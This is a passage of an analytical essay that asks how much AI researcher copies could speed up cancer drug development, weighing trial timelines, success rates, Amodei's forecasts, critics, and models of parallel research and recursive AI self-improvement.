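| Phase 2 | 32 months | 27% | Choosing which patients to treat | Tumours shrink or grow |
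| Phase 3 | 39 months | 43% | Trial design, choice of hospitals, paperwork | Hundreds of patients join, and researchers follow them |
| FDA review | 10 months | 86% | Preparing and reading the application | Regulators decide |

The times add up to just under eleven years, of which trials and review take 8.4. The 31-month figure for cell and animal tests isn't specific to cancer, because the study used it for every disease. It also leaves out the search for a target, which can take years.

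Multiplying the success rates gives 4.1%, so about 24 compounds must enter animal testing for each one approved. Newer figures for the trials are no better. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, found that between 2014 and 2023 a cancer drug entering phase 1 had only a 4.7% chance of approval. For all diseases the figure was 6.7%, down from 10.4% in an analysis published in 2014. Part of the decline may be healthy, since companies now look for signs of benefit in phase 1 and drop weak drugs sooner. But success rates in the later phases have fallen too, perhaps because researchers have already used the easiest targets.

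Trials have also been getting slower. Drugs for breast cancer took a median of 7.8 years to go from the application for human testing to approval, and other cancer drugs took 6.9 years, according to *Breast cancer drugs*. Across all diseases, the time from phase 1 to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes slow recruitment largely to the number of cancer trials. If so, many more drug candidates could make every trial slower.

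Most of the money goes to drugs that fail. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a company spends $85 million on the average successful cancer drug, or $596 million including the drugs that failed. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere brings the cost to $1.21 billion. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues found the same pattern in 38 drugs for various diseases (*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, 2025). The median direct cost was $150 million, which rose to $708 million after allowing for failures and the cost of capital.

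### Saving time and raising the success rate

Suppose discovery takes 3 years and trials and review take 7. If AI researchers made discovery instant, a drug would take 7 years instead of 10, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The number of new drugs approved each year might not change. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 5% of them win approval, patients get five new drugs a year however long discovery takes, though each one arrives three years sooner.

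If the approval rate rises from 5% to 20% and all the delays stay the same, the same 100 candidates produce 20 drugs a year instead of 5. The extra drugs start to arrive only after the better candidates have spent seven years in trials.

Fourfold is a bit generous if patients are the bottleneck, because more of the better drugs would reach the later, larger trials. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, about 6% of cancer drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, and each approval takes roughly 4,000 trial patients, including those in trials of drugs that failed. If the success rate rose to 60% in phase 2 and 65% in phase 3, about 20% of drugs would win approval, 3.4 times as many. But each approval would still take about 1,750 patients, so the same number of patients would be enough for only 2.3 times as many approvals.

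That would still be an enormous gain for cancer medicine. To get it, the copies would have to be better than today's researchers at predicting which drugs work in people. Proposing more drugs of the usual quality wouldn't be enough.

### Amodei's case for a century of biology in a decade

The best-known optimistic argument is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks more intelligence would stop helping once something else ran short, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes.

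He lists five such limits:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well.
- People impose constraints, including the laws on clinical trials.
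- The laws of physics can't be broken.

Most of these limits loosen over time. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or help improve the trial system. Amodei therefore expects that these limits will hold researchers back at first, but that researchers will gradually find ways around them, except for the laws of physics.

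His forecast depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

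Amodei has several reasons for thinking that a lack of talent limits these discoveries. The same people often make more than one of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies could pursue them at once. But he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because some rounds of experiment are unavoidable.

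The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because in 1990 nobody could have known which of many odd facts about bacteria would matter. The argument from skill is better, but it means Amodei's argument applies to copies of somebody exceptional, like Doudna. If a handful of such people make the discoveries that matter, ten thousand copies of a competent biologist may not make any for the cancer company.

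His forecast for cancer also goes beyond the trend he bases it on. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Compressing a century of ordinary progress into a decade would be a great achievement, but the reduction would still be slightly less than 95%.

### How fast a trial of a very good drug could be

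A typical cancer drug now takes eleven years to go from the first tests to approval, which is longer than Amodei's window of 5 to 10 years. His forecast therefore requires much faster trials. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a large study to show that it is worth having. Treatments that work very well are approved much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects treatments that good to take about a year each.

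The statistics partly support him. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial has to observe before it can reliably show that a drug extends life:

deaths needed ≈ 31 / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the risk of dying at any given time with the new drug, divided by the risk with the old treatment. (This assumes two groups of equal size and an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.) A drug that cuts the risk by a fifth has an *h* of 0.8 and needs about 630 deaths. One that halves the risk needs only about 65. A much better drug can therefore have a much smaller trial, although fewer deaths also means a longer wait for each one, and a small trial can miss rare side effects.

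The record for promising drugs is less encouraging. The FDA gives "breakthrough" status to drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covers drugs approved from 2015 to 2022 and finds that breakthrough drugs spent a median of 5.2 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 for drugs in no expedited programme. Saving two years is valuable, but three quarters of breakthrough drugs still took at least 3.8 years. A drug that cured most patients might be faster than any of these. The COVID vaccines took only about a year, but vaccine trials are unusually quick in a pandemic because so many people catch the disease within months.

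### What drug developers and biologists say against it

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that better AI-designed drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. However good the drug is, hospitals still have to recruit patients, the patients' bodies need time to respond, and regulators have to be satisfied.

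Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an excellent animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, which suggests that a lack of good candidates isn't the main obstacle. Researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

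Cancer is a more favourable case, as Teslo says, because a drug's effect shows sooner in tumours than in bones. But *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that cancer trials take 30% to 40% longer than trials in other fields.

One way to speed them up is to use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for longer life. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. AI researchers could help find new surrogates, but regulators have to trust those surrogates, and getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis took 12 years. In some cases, the FDA still wants evidence that patients live longer. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s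 record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that in November 2026 the FDA turned down the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because the phase 3 trial hadn't shown an improvement in survival.

Some people in the industry go further and say that it already has enough drug candidates. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, takes this view in *AI After Drug Development*. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes how Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, once offered a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company. The company replied that it already had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute". Liu has an interest in telling this story because his business is running trials, but *Uneven Frontiers*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly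 doubled in a decade while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that more drug candidates mean more treatments. They are much weaker evidence against the value of better candidates, because many of the extra ones were imitations. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* describes how 16 companies rushed to test drugs against IGF-1R, a growth-factor receptor, in 183 trials that cost an estimated $1.63 billion or more. All the drugs failed. The article suggests that herd instinct may have driven the rush, after the earlier success of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab. Ten thousand AI copies with the same training could easily make this kind of mistake together, and each failed drug would use up trial patients as well as money.

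Teslo also objects that AI would need clinical trials to learn from. Most AI systems for drug development train on experiments with cells and animals, which predict human results poorly. To predict those results well, an AI would need a lot of detailed data from people, which comes from trials. The copies could read the results of all past trials within days, but then they would have to wait for new trials like everyone else.

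Even people who expect a lot from AI worry about this. PJ Media reports that Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, told Axios in 2026 that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. He asked how to widen them before the abundance arrives. Teslo suggests that the United States copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that trial sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast. The cancer company could argue for this reform, but a legislature or regulator would have to make it.

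### How drugs found with AI have done in trials

By late 2026, companies had tested enough AI-discovered drugs in people to give some early results. The first analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which was close to the historical average.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' AI drugs with other drugs from companies of the same size. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI drugs succeeded in phase 1, again a large advantage, but the two groups did about equally well in phase 2. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more favorable phase 2 result, with 45% of drugs from AI companies advancing compared with 29%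 for the whole industry. That comparison doesn't match companies by size, and it includes few AI drugs. If 20 AI drugs had finished phase 2, for example, the difference would be nine successes instead of six.

Studies consistently find that AI drugs do well in phase 1, which suggests that AI is good at designing molecules people can safely take. Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works against the disease, is the bigger obstacle, and the evidence that AI helps there is mixed. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate of cancer drugs from 62% to 85% and changed nothing else, the share that win approval would rise from about 6% to about 8%. If the phase 2 success rate also rose, from 27% to 40%, about 12% would win approval, double the current share. This is only an illustration, because the AI results cover many diseases, not just cancer.

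There are other reasons to be cautious. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the early results came from the companies themselves. A start-up with only one or two drugs also has a strong incentive to call phase 1 a success and continue development.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people may still argue about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Santoro (2026) writes that 2026 is the first year a substantial group of AI-designed drugs has reached phase 3, but that finding molecules was never the expensive part. According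 to Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, AI hasn't yet cut costs or sped up development across the industry, and has probably contributed to the rising cost of each drug.

None of this is a good test of copied researchers, though. The largest group of programmes in Roland's analysis used AI to design a molecule, usually against a target biologists already knew, whereas an AI cancer biologist would be most useful for choosing the target. The results also come from older AI. At the typical pace, a cancer drug that finished phase 2 in late 2026 began animal tests in about 2019, before any language model could plan an experiment. It will be the 2030s before trials can show how good the AI systems of 2026 are at finding drugs.

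### Robot laboratories and simulated patients

If experiments are scarce, labs could use robots to run more of them. Amodei expects AI biologists to control laboratory robots directly or tell people what to do. Robots can work all night, handle thousands of samples at once, and record exactly what they did, including failed experiments, which people rarely publish. The Chalmers yeast system already does some of this on a small scale.

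Robots don't make cells grow any faster. Suppose it takes three months to grow tumour cells that resist a drug. In that time, a large enough robot laboratory could test 1,000 drug combinations against resistance rather than ten. But if each round of experiments depends on the last, ten rounds take two and a half years, however many robots there are. More copies of the AI would help choose what goes into each round, and good choices could reduce the number of rounds.

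Automation is also much less useful later in drug development. A mouse with a tumour needs care and months of observation, and a clinical trial needs patients who agree to take part. A robot laboratory mostly speeds up the 31 months before phase 1. It might help more indirectly, if running so many cell experiments helped researchers reject bad drugs before testing them on people.

Simulation could in principle remove the waiting, because a virtual cell runs faster with more computing power. It is hard to know, though, whether the virtual cell behaves like a real one. A simulation trained on past experiments is most reliable for drugs similar to those in its data, but researchers most need its help with new kinds of treatment. Amodei hopes only that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will reduce the number of attempts in human trials.

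Some companies already simulate whole trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials in July 2026, before the results were known. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had expected to earn $5 billion a year and the success of a melanoma vaccine. BioinvestGPT wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would work. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so this is promising but far from proof.

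Even an imperfect simulator would be valuable if it were really that accurate. Suppose 100 cancer drugs are ready for phase 3 and 43 of them would succeed. A simulator that is right five times out of six would correctly predict success for about 36 of those 43, and wrongly predict it for about 10 of the other 57. If only those 46 drugs went to phase 3, the success rate would rise from 43% to almost 80%, with fewer than half as many trials. However, about seven drugs that work would be dropped. Each remaining trial would take as long as before, because the FDA would still want results from real patients.

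### Why mathematics is different, and which cancer research resembles it

A copied researcher has none of these problems in mathematics. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof took about three days, and other researchers were building on it within a week of the announcement. Clark writes in *Import AI 480* that it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. A mathematical idea can be guessed, proved and built on by others within a month, whereas the same cycle takes more than a decade for a cancer drug, and most of the ideas turn out to be wrong.

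Some cancer research depends less on new experiments than drug development does, because it can start from existing data. Copies of the AI could reanalyse the records of old trials to find out which patients a drug helped, or search stored scans for early signs of a tumour. They would still have to confirm what they found.

They could also look for new uses for approved drugs, as Google's Co-Scientist did for leukaemia. Doctors already know the safe doses of these drugs, so a company can often skip the animal tests and phase 1. On Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, that would save 50 of the 131 months and leave nearly seven years. In the United States, doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA hasn't reviewed, so some patients might benefit before the last trial ends. But a tumour that resists all existing drugs needs a new one.

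## Estimating how much faster research would go

Extra researchers could speed up cancer research years before any patient benefits. The size of the research speedup depends mainly on the parallel exponent λ, the serial share, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Nobody has measured these for copied AI researchers, so the estimates rely on studies of people and on illustrative numbers.

### The parallel exponent

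If output grows in proportion to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers, including the people already in the field, then a thousand times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much when λ is 0.5 and 178 times as much when it is 0.75. The table uses the earlier example of a field with 100,000 people and assumes that each copy matches an average researcher.

| Copies added | Total researchers, compared with before | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.75 |
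|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.07 times |
| 1 million | 11 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| 100 million | 1,001 times | 32 times | 178 times |

Ten thousand copies would therefore barely speed up cancer research as a whole, but they would speed up a small subfield far more. If only 100 people study some rare tumour, ten thousand copies would multiply the number of researchers by about 100 and their output by 10 to 32.

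The value of 0.75 for λ is partly a convention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes it from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it. λ is hard to estimate because research gets more difficult while the number of researchers grows. The paper cites some evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites a 2024 study that attributes about half of the apparent waste from adding researchers to falling ability, since the most able people tend to go into research first. Copies of one specialist would all be equally able, which might put λ closer to 1. But they would think more alike than people do and so duplicate more of each other's work. We can't tell from studies of human researchers which effect is larger.

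Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no fixed λ can hold as the number of researchers keeps growing. Unlike a second factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

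MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a formula, suggested by Trammell, in which progress grows with the logarithm of research effort. They set it to match a λ of 0.75 for small increases from today's level. If research effort becomes 10 million times as large, this formula makes progress about 13 times as fast, while the usual one makes it 178,000 times as fast. Estimates for very large numbers of copies therefore depend mostly on which formula is used, and past data can hardly test that choice.

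Trammell suggests a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period.

### The serial share

Suppose that a share *s* of a job can't go any faster, and that *N* copies divide the rest perfectly. The job then goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

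times as fast, a formula known as Amdahl's law. If *s* is 10%, ten copies make the job 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of copies can reach 10 times.

A small test could also mislead the cancer company. If it tried ten copies on this job and calculated λ from the result, it would get 0.72. The same calculation would give 0.33 with a thousand copies and 0.17 with a million. If the company used 0.72 to plan for a million copies, it would expect research to go about 21,000 times as fast.

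The limit depends heavily on what the serial share consists of. Copies that think faster can shorten a chain of reasoning, but they can't make cells grow faster. If the 10% is half reasoning and half waiting, copies that think ten times as fast would cut the serial share to 5.5% and raise the limit from 10 to about 18. Even infinitely fast thinking would only raise it to 20. In drug development, where waiting for trials takes most of the time, the limit is much lower.

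### Whether insight has to come one step at a time

A serial share of 10% plays a large part in an argument by Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions. An AI agent can handle the familiar ones, but a person has to say what to do about the novel ones, and also has to check and correct the agent's work. The human effort a task requires is

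*H* = (ν + *c*) × *E*,

where *E* is the number of decisions, ν is the share that are novel, and *c* covers checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents reduce ν and *c*, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. The only exception is a task with nothing novel in it and nothing for a person to check.

In one calculation with invented values, Liang considers the people who direct the agents. If agents become ten times as productive, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18, because everyone produces more work for the others to fit together. The project still takes 55% as long as it did without AI.

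Liang then supposes that about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come in sequence. That would limit research to ten times its current speed, which fits Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The fit is weak evidence because the 10% is an assumption. A share of 5% would raise the limit to 20 times the current speed, and a share of 25% would lower it to 4 times.

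Liang also claims that extra copies don't help with insight at all, which seems too strong. Even if insights have to come in order, many copies can look for each one. Suppose a project needs ten insights in a row, and one copy takes 100 days on average to find each. A hundred copies searching independently could ideally find each one in a day, and finish in 10 days instead of 1,000. For that to happen, they would have to try different things and recognize the right answer when one of them found it.

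Suppose each insight also needs a 60-day experiment to confirm it. One copy takes 1,600 days and a hundred copies take 610, so the project goes only 2.6 times as fast. This seems closer to cancer research, where the main serial delay is often the experiment that follows an idea.

Evidence from mathematics mostly goes against Liang. In the Aaronson–Ambainis run, the insights came in sequence, but the whole sequence took three days. Liang's March 2026 paper described AI as "mediocre at pushing the frontier", which the proofs of that autumn contradict. Liang allowed that AI might escape the bottleneck in fields where a computer can check the results.

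Liang thinks continual learning is the most likely way for the argument to fail. If an agent learned during a task, so that the share of novel decisions was inversely proportional to the time already spent, the effort of instructing it would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. The self-directed learner in the cancer argument would do something like this, so Liang's model describes the systems of early 2026 better than it describes that learner.

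### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues found that fields need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate, a problem the copies would face even if they divided the work perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by one measure the world's research workforce grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

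Economists often describe this with the formula

growth rate of *A* = *c* × N^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. With these values, keeping up the same growth rate takes about nine times as many researchers each time technology doubles. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

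The speed-up from a fixed number of copies would therefore fade. Suppose the number of researchers rises a thousandfold overnight and then stays constant. By this formula, the first year brings about 62 years of progress at the old rate, and the first decade brings about 133. But the second decade adds only 23, and by the time it starts, progress has already slowed to 3.3 times the old rate. These figures ignore every delay from experiments, so only the pattern is informative.

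To keep progress ten times as fast for a decade, the company would have to keep adding copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would need to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. In one version of the calculation, effort first jumps 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast, and then grows by 40% a year to maintain that pace.

According to Bloom and colleagues, keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think AI could easily meet this kind of demand. They say a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms continue, it could do so at the same cost after a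 little more than a year.

This is a strong reply for the thinking part of research, and they apply it only to that part. However, the 18-fold increase in people only kept progress at its old pace. If chips improved ten times as fast, researchers would use up about 50 years' worth of ideas in five. The company would need 18 times as many copies roughly every five years, or about 80% more each year. That is well below the tenfold annual growth in AI workers that Patel expects, though he doesn't expect that growth to last forever.

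MacAskill and Moorhouse's own forecast is even more optimistic. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, which would bring more than 300 years of progress. They accept that the need for experiments and equipment would reduce this, but still expect at least a century's worth, partly because fast fields can make up for slow ones. They say there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none, so their forecast could come true without helping the cancer company.

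### Why AI research could speed itself up

In AI research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies can then improve the software again. Cancer research doesn't have this feedback loop, because knowing more about tumours doesn't let a computer run more copies of an AI cancer biologist.

Suppose *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies, N grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the formula gives

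growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β).

Progress speeds up over time if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. For example, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 19% faster. With the same λ and a β of 1, each doubling makes it 16% slower.

The β of 2.4 for the whole economy would rule out any acceleration if it applied to AI software. But at 1.25% a year, the economy's technology takes about 55 years to double, while the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled in months. The difficulty of finding new ideas has evidently risen much more slowly in AI software than in the whole economy, at least per doubling.

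In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 for this formula. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Past data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. If we keep Chan and colleagues' ratio but set λ to 0.75, β becomes 0.54 and progress takes about 30 months to become ten times as fast. That is still very fast, but people would have a year longer to notice the speedup than if λ were 1.40.

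The ratio is also uncertain. In two of the three areas, its 90% range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, so the true ratio could be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could also be higher.

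### What could weaken the feedback

AI researchers need computing power for experiments, much as biologists need laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the copies can't replace experiments with better thinking, running more of them might achieve very little.

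Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of computing power needn't stop the acceleration. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at leading companies, the two can hardly replace each other. A thousand copies with enough computing power to test the ideas of ten would then produce about as much as ten. The data were limited, and nobody knows which model is more accurate. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones quite well, so the answer may depend on how much better the copies get at making such predictions.

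The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time, as some models predict, only if the rounds keep getting shorter and approach zero length. In one of its examples, AI takes over improving computer chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, but the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Chip speed would become infinite after four years.

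If no round can be shorter than three months, about how long a large training run can take, speed still rises 16-fold in the first 3.75 years and 16-fold every year after that. This would be an extraordinary acceleration, so Ord's result is reassuring only about the most extreme predictions.

Trammell adds that the copies would need better and better ways to divide their work. If these improve as quickly as the number of copies grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, research accelerates more slowly, and if they improve too slowly, research becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. The switch from people to AI might bring a large one-time gain, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records.

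Some tasks may also remain for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software that lets more AI systems run from software that lets them take over tasks only people could do. The paper assumes that progress on one task can't fully make up for a lack of progress on another. In the simplest case, if people still had to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Running more copies of the same model wouldn't raise that limit, but an AI that cut people's share to 5% would double it.

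### How likely researchers think acceleration is

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and about 80% for making more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say the chance for software is roughly even, but they cite the Forethought piece, which MacAskill co-wrote, so their estimate isn't independent.

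Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that a software-driven intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. Their estimate is much less dramatic than Chan and colleagues' central case, partly because they allow for limits on how efficient software can get.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Nobody should take the infinity literally, but the result shows how much progress in one field can speed up progress in others. The model also includes a financial effect, in which faster growth funds more research. In the same way, a successful cancer company could speed itself up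 a little by spending its profits on more copies of its AI researcher.

### What companies have measured so far

By late 2026, companies had enough experience with AI researchers to compare with these models. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That would make the feedback about three fifths as strong as it needs to be for progress to accelerate by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

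This is a rough calculation, and engineers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Liang describes an experiment by METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. AI made them 19% slower, though they thought it had made them 20% faster. The experiment used early-2025 tools, which were much weaker than today's, so only the finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect still applies.

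According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is consistent with METR's central estimate that AI capabilities were recently advancing about twice as fast as before, because AI also helps with the other 74%.

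Google DeepMind's experience was less encouraging. Decrypt reports that in October the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both could be true if AI research is getting harder, since a company might then need increasing help from AI just to keep its old pace. The October finding deserves more weight, though, because it rests on measurements rather than a remark in an interview.

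Ordinary software companies show a similar gap between work and results. MIT Sloan describes a 2026 study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, those figures would fit if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. The gap may shrink as AI takes over testing and planning. A similar gap in cancer research could be much harder to close, because much of the other work happens in laboratories and hospitals.

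Cunningham and colleagues warn that the feedback might also be narrow. AI systems could get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at other jobs. AI research would then speed up while the cancer specialist hardly improved.

Past forecasts are a reason not to be too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but they had solved 94% by September. This is good evidence that AI systems may become competent researchers sooner than most people expect. It is much weaker evidence of how much thousands of them would speed up a field like cancer research,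 because benchmark scores can rise without slow experiments such as growing tumours.
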